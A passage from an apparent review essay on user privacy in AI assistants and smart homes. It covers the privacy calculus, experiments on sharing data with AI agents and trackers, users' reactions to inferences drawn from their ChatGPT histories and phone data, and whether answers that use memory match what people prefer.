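Smart home devices record what people do, so there may be no information users can choose to withhold. Someone who wanted to hide their sleeping hours from a learning thermostat would have to stop adjusting the heating. People therefore resist in more physical ways. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) reports that some users disconnect devices or limit their functions, and *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speakers in Saudi homes, lists three similar tactics in its title. All of these tactics give up some or all of the device's benefit, whereas a chatbot user who leaves out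 a bank card number loses almost nothing.

### Do these reasons amount to weighing?

A reason looks like weighing benefit against risk if a change in either should change the decision. By that test, some of the seven types of reason fit the privacy calculus well and others fit only partly.

| Reason | What should change the person's mind | Does it look like weighing? |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | A less helpful service, or a greater risk | Yes |
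| Relationship | A break in the bond, such as a companion that forgets | Partly, since people fear a loss but also share out of affection or guilt |
| Trust in the company | A breach, a new owner or a broken promise | Yes, if trust is a belief about risk rather than a liking for the company |
| Nothing to hide | Learning what the system can infer | Yes, with a low estimate of harm |
| Resignation | A way to refuse that clearly works | Disputed |
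| Loss of control | A control that people can see working | Partly, since some mind the intrusion even when they expect no harm |
| Wrong portrait | The power to correct entries or let them expire | Partly, since errors make the service less useful, but people also resent the label |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that users continually weigh the benefits of memory against its risks, but Ma and colleagues conclude that as people grew closer to an AI partner, disclosure became less of a calculation and more a part of keeping the relationship going. Both may be right about the people they interviewed, since a student working on an assignment and a person in love with an AI partner have different things at stake.

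The interviewers' questions may also have caused some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues asked about the advantages and disadvantages of memory, and people who have just listed both will sound as if they are weighing them. Ma and colleagues asked how the relationship had moved from exploration to intimacy and sometimes to a breakup, so their participants told stories about closeness. The interviewers in the Saudi study asked whether a product recommendation from a smart speaker would count as a breach of privacy. Someone who had ignored such recommendations for years would have to take a position on the spot.

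People can also misjudge their own reasons. In the gift card experiment, the card that shoppers started with strongly affected whether they kept their purchases anonymous, but few people would say that they share data because a setting was already on. A man who says he has nothing to hide may have believed this before he accepted an assistant's memory, or he may have thought of it when an interviewer asked why he had never turned the memory off.

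People also cannot give reasons about things they did not notice. Thirteen of Entezami and Endres's 20 participants said that ChatGPT had personalised their websites, but all their examples were about content, such as a work history it had filled in, and nobody mentioned the design or the code. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked AI models for 800 websites and changed only the name and age of the person asking. On one of the tasks, GPT-4.1 wrote about 165 lines of code for younger people and 138 for older ones. An older user who received the plainer site could not have known there was a difference to object to.

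## Scenario experiments: which features change people's answers

In a scenario experiment, researchers describe an invented situation, change one feature of it and see whether people's answers change. This lets them detect influences that interviews can miss, because interviews rely on people to name what influenced them.

Suppose researchers want to know whether people mind a health insurer getting a thermostat's records. They write two descriptions that are identical except that the maker keeps the records in one and passes them to an insurer in the other, then randomly assign each reader to one description. With enough readers, the two groups will be about equally fond of gadgets and equally worried about privacy, so a large difference between their average answers almost certainly comes from the insurer. Random assignment avoids a problem with the surveys, where a general liking for AI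 could raise both trust and willingness to share.

Some researchers instead show each participant both versions. That takes fewer people, but it reveals what the experiment is testing, and a feature may seem more important when it is the only difference between two descriptions.

Researchers usually measure an effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At a d of 0.4, a typical size in this research, a random member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group about 61% of the time. A feature can therefore matter while many people in the two groups still answer alike.

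### What the data is and what it is for

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had 203 American adults train an imaginary personal assistant. For each request to pass certain data to a certain tool, participants chose to allow it always, allow it this time only, refuse it this time, or never allow it. The requests covered eight areas of life, and the researchers included data that the task did not need in a quarter of the permission questions.

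People chose "always" for 56% of entertainment requests, 49% of health and fitness requests, 32% of shopping requests and 22% of financial ones. The higher figure for health than for shopping suggests they weren't simply guarding their most intimate facts. Contextual integrity could explain it, since medical details are ordinary in a hospital booking tool. Financial details are also ordinary in a banking tool, yet people chose "always" for only 25% of its requests, probably because the harm from a mistake mattered more to them than whether the information suited the setting.

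The task seemed to matter too. For files in cloud storage, people chose "always" 28% of the time for social tasks, 23% for work and 18% for travel. But the travel files were documents such as passport scans, so either the task or the sensitivity of the data could explain the gap.

A better test of purpose is whether the task needed the data. Before giving permissions, participants selected the data they thought the assistant would need, so the researchers could compare those beliefs with what it actually needed. The table shows the share of requests that participants allowed, either once or always.

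| | Participant thought the task needed the data | Participant thought it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The task needed the data | 89% | 67% |
| The task did not need the data | 78% | 38% |

People were much more willing to let the assistant share data when they believed it was useful for the task, even if they were wrong. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so people who tended to see data as useful may have been more willing to share it to begin with. The 38% is harder to explain, because in those cases people allowed the assistant to share data they had correctly judged useless for the task, even though every question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. Under the privacy calculus, people should refuse a disclosure that has no benefit if it carries any risk. They may have seen no risk, or they may have clicked through quickly because nothing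 was at stake.

Wu and colleagues then built software to predict people's "always" and "never" answers, and it was right 85% of the time. Predicting "always" every time would have been right about 69% of the time. When the software had only a person's demographics, experience with AI and stated privacy concerns, its accuracy was 67%, slightly below that baseline. Giving it the person's decisions on one to four earlier queries raised accuracy to 78%. People's past choices therefore predicted their next choice better than their descriptions of themselves did. Even with the full history, the software would have shared the data in about 15% of the cases where the person had said never.

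These requests were mostly for recognisable items such as a passport number or a diary entry. People may judge information quite differently when the system infers it by itself. In *I know even if you don't tell me*, Asthana, Im and colleagues (2024) studied people's preferences about AI that infers sensitive information to personalise a service.

### Who receives it

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults spent three days talking to ARC, a research voice assistant that leads sessions on memory, mood, exercise and social life. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they were with seven types of data going to three recipients. Their average ratings were 5.50 for use by the assistant, 5.28 for sharing with their clinicians and 5.05 for sharing with people who help care for them.

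The type of data affected comfort more than the recipient did. Comfort averaged 5.89 for demographic details, 4.90 for voice recordings and 4.59 for the memories people had recounted. Data type accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings and recipient for about 1%. Comfort with sharing a given type of data also depended somewhat on who would get it, so a single sharing switch cannot match people's preferences. Viranda and colleagues suggest letting someone use sleep data for their own sessions while keeping it out of a relative's summary.

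The preference for the assistant is less certain than it looks. Participants rated clinicians and carers on the second day and the assistant on the third, so an extra day of pleasant conversation may have raised its ratings. The question about the assistant also included a benefit to the participant, personalised support. Participants who were comfortable with "the AI" using a memory may not have pictured a company holding it. In this study, a university ran the system, and the software did not store the audio.

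The same study suggests that people may not judge the benefit well. Participants rated the tailoring of their conversations at nearly 4 out of 5. But in the transcripts, ARC's replies matched a participant's own background only slightly more closely than they matched other participants' backgrounds (d = 0.08). The comparison could have missed changes in tone or pace. Still, much of what felt personal probably came from ARC staying on the right subject, which requires far less data about the individual.

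### Whether a person is watching

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments on workplace tracking with 3,499 people. The experiments changed only whether an algorithm or a person analysed the tracking results. In the first, 117 students had to choose which version of an app would monitor them during a laboratory test that week, and 79% chose the algorithm. They had read that both versions improved performance by 65%, so they did not choose the algorithm simply because it seemed more effective.

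Raveendhran and Fast argue that people fear being judged by a human observer and feel less free under that judgement. In their second experiment, 215 business students rated two job offers that differed only in whether a person or an algorithm analysed data from a badge recording their social interactions. The students expected less judgement and more freedom with the algorithm, and these two ratings together statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the algorithm's advantage. But the students gave all the ratings in one sitting, so those who disliked one offer could have rated it lower on everything.

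In *When and why consumers prefer human‑free behavior tracking products* (2024), the same researchers, Raveendhran and Fast, tested the idea with 2,601 more participants on products that people buy for themselves. The table gives average ratings for both sets of experiments on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Situation | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-taking app (students saw both versions) | 117 | 5.10 | 3.81 | 1.29 |
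| Job with a tracking badge (students saw both versions) | 215 | 3.54 | 2.66 | 0.88 |
| Tracking badge in a current job | 1,101 | 3.10 | 2.70 | 0.40 |
| Sleep tracker | 600 | 3.79 | 3.05 | 0.74 |
| Health and fitness watch | 601 | 4.30 | 3.53 | 0.77 |
| Fitness watch, after questions about one's own fitness | 599 | 4.41 | 3.82 | 0.59 |
| Dance tracker, to lose weight | 801 for both dance rows | 4.39 | 3.84 | 0.55 |
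| Dance tracker, for a televised competition | | 4.07 | 5.06 | −0.99 |

The preference appeared in every setting but one. For the consumer products, the effect size (d) ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The gap was smaller, about 0.22, for the badge in a current job when each person read about only one kind of tracking. Promising employees that the company would not use the data for personnel decisions raised acceptance by 0.30 points, compared with 0.40 for removing the human analyst.

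When people imagined training for a televised dance competition, they preferred an expert coach to an algorithm. Raveendhran and Fast attribute this to a need for feedback from someone who understands performing in public. Under the privacy calculus, the larger benefit of an expert coach would outweigh the discomfort of being watched. Fear of judgement is also an incomplete explanation. In the fitness experiment that began with questions about people's own bodies, worry about judgement accounted for the preference among women but not among men or across the whole sample, and the researchers had not planned to test for a difference between women and men.

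These ratings mostly measure which kind of tracking people dislike less. In both badge experiments, even tracking by an algorithm scored below neutral. In another experiment, 1,063 people imagined working at a consulting firm. 82% liked their situation if the firm did not track them, compared with 47% if an algorithm tracked them and about 41% if a person did. Replacing the human analyst with an algorithm therefore raised the share by 6 or 7 percentage points, and removing the tracking raised it by another 35.

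People's comfort also depends on believing that no one will look at their data. Buyers can rarely check this, and in most of these experiments participants just read in the scenario that it was true.

### When software acts on someone's behalf

People may like having a machine observe them but not want it to pass on information. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 169 American adults judged messages that shared private information, such as the new routine of a friend who had survived partner violence. Some participants imagined that a person was sending the message, and others that the sender's AI assistant was sending it automatically. Participants also judged the messages from different roles, as the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about.

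Each situation had nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The least revealing version in this example said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing gave the friend's name, the park where she jogged and the organisation whose meeting she had attended.

Having an AI assistant share people's news did not make them more or less accepting overall. But acceptance fell as names and other details made the assistant's message more identifiable, whereas such details made no clear difference when people shared their own news.

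Recipients' answers depended most on whether an assistant had sent the message. When the message was about the sender, they accepted the named versions 28 to 30 percentage points less often if it came from an assistant. When it was about someone else, the drop was 13 to 15 points. Recipients were also 14 to 16 points more willing to accept detailed messages about an unnamed third person if an assistant had sent them, and it is unclear why. The people whose information was being shared showed no reliable change in their judgement of any version, although under the privacy calculus they should have reacted most, since they had the most to lose.

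The comparison changed both whether AI was involved and, apparently, whether the sender could check the message. Participants in the AI groups read that the assistant would share the information "automatically". Senders may have objected more to losing that check than to the involvement of AI. Adding a third group, in which the assistant drafts the message and the sender approves it, would separate the two effects. The answer would matter for personal agents such as OpenAI's dots.

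In *The Privacy–Proactivity Paradox*, Atabaki Nia and Mirhoseini (2026) look more directly at AI that acts without being asked. They propose that this initiative changes both the benefits people expect and the risks they perceive, and that these in turn affect whether people give the AI access to their data. They also ask whether accountability and explanations alter the effect on perceived risk. Their abstract reports no findings, so the paper is better evidence of what researchers expect than of how people respond.

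### Telling people more

If people refuse because they don't know what a company does with their data, an explanation should help. *Beyond the Personalization–Privacy Paradox* (Karwatzki, Dytynko and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 286 Germans, most of them under 35, who looked at screenshots of a new website for finding concerts and other events. Half saw only a link to a privacy policy, while the other half saw what data the company would hold about a user, why, for how long, and how to object. Separately, the researchers varied whether the site only offered a search or made personal recommendations.

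Participants noticed the extra information, but it did not reliably change how willing they were to disclose data (p = 0.20). Personal event recommendations did make people more willing, but only those who placed less value on privacy.

Karwatzki and colleagues suggest that openness signals fairness but also reminds people how much the company collects, and that the two effects cancel out. If so, one might expect openness to affect privacy-minded people differently from others, but the experiment found no sign of that (p = 0.89). The result may be consistent with Culnan and Armstrong's, because a company can list the data it stores without promising to handle it fairly.

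The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. It could reliably detect a d of about 0.5, but it would have missed a true effect of 0.22, like the one for the tracking badge, about half the time. The researchers' advice that companies should spend less on transparency and more on other things is therefore hasty. People in the shopping experiment who paid extra for better privacy were choosing between sellers, whereas the German participants saw only one site.

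### How far to trust the answers

Scenario experiments are more reliable for comparing versions of a system than for estimating how many people would accept it. If people rate a sleep tracker 0.74 points higher when nobody looks at the data, then whether anyone looks probably matters outside the experiment too. But the ratings are not enough to predict what share of people would buy the tracker, because buying also depends on the price, the alternatives and whatever else the description left out.

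Even the differences between scenarios may be larger than they would be in everyday use. In the experiment on messages, the researchers highlighted the names and details and told participants to judge by those alone, but someone reading a friend's message on a phone might not notice that it names a third person. The researchers also chose situations that broke ordinary privacy norms, so the acceptance rates don't describe everyday messages.

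People's answers also varied a great deal. When the same person judged two different situations, their answers agreed on 64% of the message versions on average. When two people judged the same situation in the same role, they agreed on 59%. Random yes-or-no answers would agree 50% of the time. So neither the situation nor the person fully determined the answer, and an average effect is a poor guide to how one user will respond.

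General attitudes are a poor guide to these specific answers. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) combined data from five published studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. It gave nine AI models information about each of 1,000 participants and had them predict that person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model matched 40% of the answers, compared with a little over a fifth for random guessing. A person's stated privacy attitudes were often not the most useful information for these predictions.

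Flemings and Annavaram connect this result with the privacy paradox. But most of the behaviour they predicted was answers to other questionnaires, so the gap between attitude and choice appears even before people act. A better predictor might also find patterns that these models did not detect, although larger models and more reasoning hardly improved the results.

Only a few of these experiments went beyond asking people to imagine a system. The older adults had used the assistant whose data practices they rated, and the students choosing an app believed it would monitor them. The students' ratings matched their choices, but both versions of the app were free, and neither required them to give up a service they already relied on.

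According to Karwatzki and colleagues, researchers often settle for invented situations because tricking people into giving away real data would be unethical, and studying the users of a real service would leave out everyone whose concerns had kept them from joining. A scenario can include those people, but it makes refusal as easy as clicking a lower number, whereas an employee who objects to a real tracking badge may have to find another job.

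A scenario also takes only minutes, while a habit-learning system improves and learns more over months. People's reactions can change in that time, as those of the monitored Helsinki residents did. Someone who rates an imaginary sleep tracker gives a first impression, which might change after nights of useful advice or an unwelcome discovery.

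## Reactions to inferences drawn from one's own data

To learn how people react to conclusions about themselves, researchers have to run software over real records and show each person the result, because rating an imaginary sleep tracker involves none of a person's own data. Two teams did this with language models in 2026. Monteiro and colleagues analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 18 people, who reacted mostly with curiosity. Radway, Robert and colleagues, in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, analyzed data from the phones of 465 people, who said afterwards that they would be less willing to share that kind of data.

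### Twelve inferences each

Participants uploaded their exported ChatGPT histories to Monteiro and colleagues' tool, the Reflective Layer, which drew an average of about 411 inferences per person from up to 100 recent conversations. If someone had mentioned working as a software engineer at Google, for example, it might infer a salary of $180,000 to $250,000.

Participants browsed the results for 15 to 20 minutes, then picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. The tool added the remaining inference it scored as most sensitive in each category. Each person rated twelve inferences, except one who had only one inference about relationships, for a total of 215. About half of the ratings therefore concerned inferences chosen for their sensitivity, which were the most likely to bother people.

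Even so, the average comfort rating was 3.97 out of 5. On the same scale, participants afterwards rated their interest at 4.33 on average, their fear at 1.72 and how upset they felt at 1.67. One participant said the tool was "almost like a journal" because it showed patterns they had not seen when reading the old chats.

Some reactions were stronger than the average suggests, and 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2. One woman came across an inference about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. It reminded her of that hard time and made her realise how much she had told OpenAI. She reported both interest and distress, and attributed the distress to that inference.

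Monteiro and colleagues compare their participants' general curiosity with earlier research in which a privacy dashboard reduced people's concern. But they measured feelings only after participants had seen the inferences, so they couldn't tell whether concern had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The setting may also have encouraged this curiosity, since participants had volunteered for a university study and the researchers saw only the inferences that participants chose to share. Most of the ChatGPT users whom Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed were unpleasantly surprised by what the product itself remembered.

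### Surprise and intrusion

Participants rated how far they agreed that an inference "feels like a violation of my personal boundaries" (intrusiveness) and that they had not expected the system to make it (surprise). Comfort was very low when both ratings were high.

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
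| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The other 98 inferences, which got middling ratings or were surprising but not intrusive, must have averaged about 3.9, given the overall average of 3.97. Surprising inferences therefore seem to do limited harm when they aren't intrusive, and some people enjoy them.

The link between intrusiveness and comfort is partly built into the questions, since someone who agrees that an inference violates their boundaries is unlikely to say they are comfortable with it. The statement about surprise is neutral, so its link to comfort is more informative. Among intrusive inferences, comfort was 1.43 points lower for the surprising ones than for the expected ones, although only 12 were expected. Surprise also predicted lower comfort in a statistical model that accounted for intrusiveness.

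Fifteen of the 18 participants asked, in some form, how the system could have known. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not foreseen that her chats could lead to that conclusion, though she did not dispute it or regret anything she had typed.

The privacy calculus can explain this reaction. An unexpected correct guess suggests that the system could work out other things too, so it may raise a person's estimate of the chance of harm. Participants did then ask what else it might infer, how long it would keep the results and who would use them. But surprise can also mean that the person never agreed to anything like this, which would be a reason to object even if harm were unlikely. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some people beforehand what a system can infer. The warning should help if people object because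 they hadn't agreed, but if they object to the risk, it might only make them worry sooner.

### Needless, exposing or wrong

Discomfort had different causes, and Monteiro and colleagues sorted them by comparing the ratings for accuracy, usefulness and comfort.

| Problem | How participants rated the inference | Number out of 215 | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless | Accurate, but not worth the system knowing | 23 | How a woman goes about planning | Limit its use or let it expire |
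| Exposing | Accurate, but uncomfortable | 15 | The subject of unpublished research | Keep it from other recipients, or never infer it |
| Wrong | Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 | A single request treated as a habit | Correct or withdraw it |

Of the 24 participants, 23 described at least one needless inference. Twelve objected because the inference came from a part of their life unrelated to their main use of ChatGPT, as contextual integrity would predict. One who used ChatGPT mostly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or feelings. Nine could not see how the knowledge would improve the answers they received. The count of 23 is a looser measure of discomfort than the other two counts, because a person can think an inference useless without minding it. Some inferences may also be counted as both needless and exposing.

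Inferences that people found exposing tended to concern things that could hurt them if others found out. One participant described an inference about gender identity, drawn from a conversation about legal records, as a bit of a violation and mentioned the political climate. Another did not want anyone to learn what was new in unpublished research. A more accurate system would not reassure people in these cases, because these inferences are dangerous to disclose when they are correct.

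Wrong inferences often came from text that was not about the user. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed ideas for a class called "acting for business" and found "acting" listed as an interest. Participants had entered this text for a particular task and did not regard it as a description of themselves. Some errors arose because other people used the same account.

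Participants were much more likely to feel uncomfortable about inferences they rated as inaccurate. Of the 34 they rated as inaccurate, 22 (65%) made them uncomfortable, compared with 15 of the 166 (9%) they rated as accurate.

Monteiro and colleagues argue from these results that privacy and usefulness need not conflict. An assistant that wrongly believes its user wants to be an actor will annoy them and give worse advice, so letting people correct the belief improves both privacy and usefulness. Across all the inferences, people were more comfortable with those they thought useful for the system to know (a correlation of 0.61). This weakens the assumption, common in research on the privacy calculus, that every gain in privacy reduces convenience. But the argument applies only to wrong or needless inferences. An assistant that remembered a researcher's unpublished work might help them better,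 and the researcher would lose that benefit by keeping the work secret.

### Who may use the conclusion

Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference.

| | AI company, to improve later conversations | Advertisers, to show relevant adverts | Third-party tools, to act on the person's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Inferences about interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
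| Inferences about relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants who scored 6 or more out of 7 on a version of the IUIPC scale of privacy concern averaged 3.56 for the AI company. They accepted a company they had chosen despite their worry about companies in general.

Several people described this as a bargain. One said that help with writing emails outweighed having personal boundaries violated, and so had "signed away that violation". This closely matches the privacy calculus. The ratings fit it too, because people were more comfortable with the AI company using an inference if they thought it useful, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers using it. Users benefit from a better answer, whereas much of the benefit of a better-targeted advert goes to the advertiser.

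Some participants also feared that advertisers would use an inferred weakness, such as a health problem or trouble managing time, to manipulate them. An advert is at least visible, and one participant thought it would be creepier for an assistant to quietly change how it talked to its user.

Each question tied a recipient to a purpose, so the ratings don't show whether people objected to advertisers themselves or to being advertised to. The rating for third-party tools is also uncertain, because about half of the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising and gave both the same score for 137 of the 215 inferences. Participants who did see a difference wanted to approve each action, at least at first. OpenAI's dots don't fit any one question, because the company that holds the chats also supplies the agent that acts on them.

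### What an app inferred from 465 phones

Radway and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and first asked how comfortable they would be letting a social media app such as Facebook or TikTok see their photos, calendar, contacts and location. Participants then installed an app called PRIVA-SEE, gave it access to the same kinds of data, waited about three minutes and read five inferences about themselves. Afterward they answered the question about social media apps again. They received $15 for about half an hour.

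PRIVA-SEE uploaded only ten photos per person, but it prioritised revealing ones, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". Some of the inferences it showed people were bland, such as a guess that someone owned a home in the suburbs, but others concerned health. It inferred from calendar entries that one person had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and was taking the drug Concerta. It inferred that another person, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition, because a paediatric genetics clinic was among their contacts.

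Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. The most common errors were about money, often because the app inferred that a person living in a well-off area was well off too.

People were somewhat more comfortable with accurate inferences, saying they were comfortable with 66% of them and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.263), with accuracy explaining less than a tenth of the variation in comfort.

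When an accurate inference made people uncomfortable, the main reason was sensitivity, and 65% of their explanations mentioned that the subject was private. One person who saw an inference about recovery from addiction worried about making it obvious "who in my life is in recovery". Participants who were comfortable often said that the information was not sensitive, was obvious, or was already on a site such as LinkedIn.

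Some participants enjoyed inferences that wrongly made them seem richer or more successful, but one who called themselves "so broke" feared that a tax authority or a burglar might believe such an error. So how comfortable people are with a wrong inference depends partly on whether it flatters them and partly on who might act on it.

Comfort with sharing fell for all four kinds of data, most for photos and least for contacts, which people had already been reluctant to share. Radway and colleagues report the fall as a change in the odds of giving a higher comfort rating. If a typical participant had a 50% chance of rating their comfort above a certain point on the scale before using the app, the chance afterwards would be about 24% for photos, 31% for calendars, 32% for location and 37% for contacts.

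The fall was steeper among people who had disliked the inferences drawn from their data. Radway and colleagues add that it was steepest when the inferences were also accurate, but their estimates give little support for this. For photos, calendars and location, the apparent effect of accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

An optional final question asked people to write about whether they would change which permissions they granted, and about 52% said they would. Of all participants, 21.5% said they now better understood what the data contained, 14% that they better understood what an app could infer from it, and 16.3% that they would share less. Another 28% said they would not change, about a quarter of them because they were already careful. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable with sharing.

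Radway and colleagues questioned the same people before and after, so they have better evidence than DuckDuckGo that learning more makes people less willing to share their data. But they had no comparison group that spent the half hour on something else. People who have just read several privacy warnings may give more cautious answers whatever the app tells them, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their worry to please them. They also did not check whether participants later changed any settings on their phones.

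### Why curiosity in one study and retreat in the other

The studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. PRIVA-SEE's users rated their comfort with their five inferences at about 3.5 out of 5 on average, against 3.97 in the ChatGPT study, so both groups were more comfortable than not with the inferences themselves. Participants in the phone study became more guarded when asked a different question, about what they would let a social media company see in future. Someone could be fascinated by a list of inferences and still decide to block access to their photos, but Monteiro and colleagues never asked whether participants would now tell ChatGPT less, and Radway and colleagues did not measure curiosity.

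Who receives the inferences probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two groups' reactions. ChatGPT users were judging a company they had chosen, for a service they used nearly every day, while PRIVA-SEE's users were judging Facebook or TikTok, which do not obviously need calendar data. When the ChatGPT users had to imagine advertisers holding the inferences about them, their comfort also dropped, to 2.58.

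Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?*, used a browser extension to show people how trackers followed them around the web. 57% of those who saw Google's guesses about traits such as their age and income called them creepy, but 82% thought it was creepy that a data broker could sell the information.

The data differed as well. People know that what they type to ChatGPT goes to ChatGPT, but they save contacts and calendar entries for their own use, and few would expect a clinic's phone number to lead to a conclusion about a child. Phone data also contains a lot of information about other people, and about 24% of PRIVA-SEE's inferences were about "you or someone close to you". Participants in the ChatGPT study could see the messages behind each conclusion as they rated it, whereas PRIVA-SEE's users saw the app's reasoning only after they had rated all five.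 If conclusions are unsettling because people don't know how a system reached them, that order would have made the phone inferences more unsettling.

PRIVA-SEE's users also called more of its inferences inaccurate to some degree (31%, compared with 16% in the ChatGPT study), and errors lowered comfort in both studies.

The make-up of the samples is harder to judge. Monteiro and colleagues studied 18 people who were very familiar with AI. Fourteen disliked at least one inference, but with so small a sample, that is compatible with a true share of about 52% to 94%. The two groups seem similar in general privacy concern, since PRIVA-SEE's users averaged 5.78 out of 7 on the IUIPC scale and half of the ChatGPT users scored 6 or more. Both studies leave out people who would not hand over their data. About half of the eligible people on Prolific declined to take part in the phone study, so the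 general population would probably be less comfortable with such inferences than either group.

People's reactions may depend as much on what a display shows them as on who they are. In 2021, Farke and colleagues found that looking through Google's My Activity page, which lists what a person has searched for and watched, made people less concerned about data collection and more aware of its benefits. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), members of the same team suggest that this is because the page shows the activities but not what Google does with them.

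Reitinger and colleagues have experimental evidence that the way data is displayed affects how people react to inferences. They randomly assigned 200 people to use different versions of their extension for a week. Almost half of those who saw only summary statistics were comfortable with trackers inferring their interests, compared with less than a quarter of those who saw details of, for example, their late-night browsing. A company that wants to look open could therefore choose a page that reassures people without telling them much. The Reflective Layer does not fit this pattern neatly, because it showed people conclusions and most of them remained curious. But it asked about advertisers and other outside uses only after people had explored the conclusions.

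### Does being right make it creepier?

Studies disagree on whether people find accurate inferences creepier than mistaken ones. Radway and colleagues expected that they would, because an accurate inference shows that the company knows them, but found the opposite. In a study by Reitinger and colleagues, people found some of the more accurate pictures creepier, and 61% agreed, when asked directly, that accuracy and creepiness were related.

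Reitinger and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people find accurate pictures of their data creepier. Ratings of accuracy and creepiness rose together for a picture summarising the adverts a person had been shown, with a correlation of 0.57, but had no reliable relationship for a chart of the times of day when the person was browsing. When they combined all the pictures in one analysis and held other reactions constant, such as worry about privacy, people who thought a picture described them accurately had about 20% lower odds of finding it creepier. Earlier studies of the interests that Twitter and Google inferred for advertising had also found that accurate inferences made people more comfortable.

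One possible explanation for these differing results is that accuracy reassures people that the system has described them fairly, but also worries them by showing how closely it has watched them. Accuracy should therefore make people react worse to a list of adverts, which is mainly evidence of watching, and better to an inferred love of hiking, which is mainly a description. The combined analysis fits this account, since holding worry about privacy constant removes much of the negative effect and leaves the reassurance. However, the study was not designed to test this explanation.

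When an inference was accurate, about 34% of PRIVA-SEE users' explanations for being comfortable with it mentioned its accuracy, as did about 16% of their explanations for being uncomfortable. Users thus counted accuracy in an inference's favour more often than against it, at least when the subject was not sensitive.

It is hard to predict which inferences another person will mind. Reitinger and colleagues expected people with later bedtimes to mind the bedtime chart more, but those people did not. Of the people who saw the detailed version, 85% found at least one picture creepy, but no single picture seemed creepy to more than 66% of them. A company that decides for its users which topics are sensitive will protect some people from inferences they don't mind and leave others exposed to inferences they do mind.

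### Preferring an answer is not consent

A person may accept that an assistant knows something about them and still not want it brought up. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers that used people's memories with answers that did not. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent queries, edited the profile, and added events from their past month. A language model then answered each query twice, once with nine relevant memories and once with none. Participants chose the answer they preferred without being told which was which. Removing unreliable responses left 821 judgments from 87 people.

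They also varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

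Memory helped about as often as it hurt, and people liked the answers less when the model was pushed to use more of it. Under the middle instruction, people preferred answers that used memory more often than not with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the answer without it by 59.5% to 30.7%.

One participant asked whether to watch some films in one sitting or over several evenings. The AI had to ask which films when it had no memory, but with memory it recognised a trilogy and suggested one film a night, and the participant slightly preferred this answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. With memory, the AI scheduled the main work for noon, when the participant was said to be most productive, but the participant thought the general advice given without memory was much better. Neither participant gave a reason, but a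 suggestion to start at noon may be no use to someone who asks later in the day.

These figures probably exaggerate how often memory matters, because the researchers selected only the 15 queries from each person's list for which memory changed the answer most, leaving out the many everyday questions where it would change little. People were also not entirely consistent. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

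People disliked answers that assumed more about them than the question justified, and they preferred answers that used memory more often when the memory was relevant to the question. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study also complained about needless inferences. Automatic judges did not detect this dislike. In cases where people had a strong preference, an AI model predicting their choices picked the answer with memory 67% of the time, while people chose it only 45% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to improve an assistant would teach it to mention its users' lives more often than they like.

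The researchers therefore trained a predictor on people's actual choices. It correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, compared with 55% for always guessing that the person would prefer the answer without memory. They warn that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information, and that patterns learned from many people may not hold for an individual.

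A product's designers could easily confuse wanting an answer that uses personal information with wanting that information stored. If a predictor indicates that Alice would like her assistant to take her recurring fever into account, it has predicted only which of two answers she would choose once the assistant already has the information. She might choose that answer and still wish the assistant had never stored the information. The predictor also gets more than a quarter of strong preferences wrong, and a wrong guess about whether to keep a health record does more harm than one about film advice.

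Participants also did not have to decide whether a better answer was worth letting an assistant keep information they would have preferred to hide. The researchers told them to judge only which answer they would rather receive, and asked them to leave sensitive information out of their profiles.

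## Choices with money at stake

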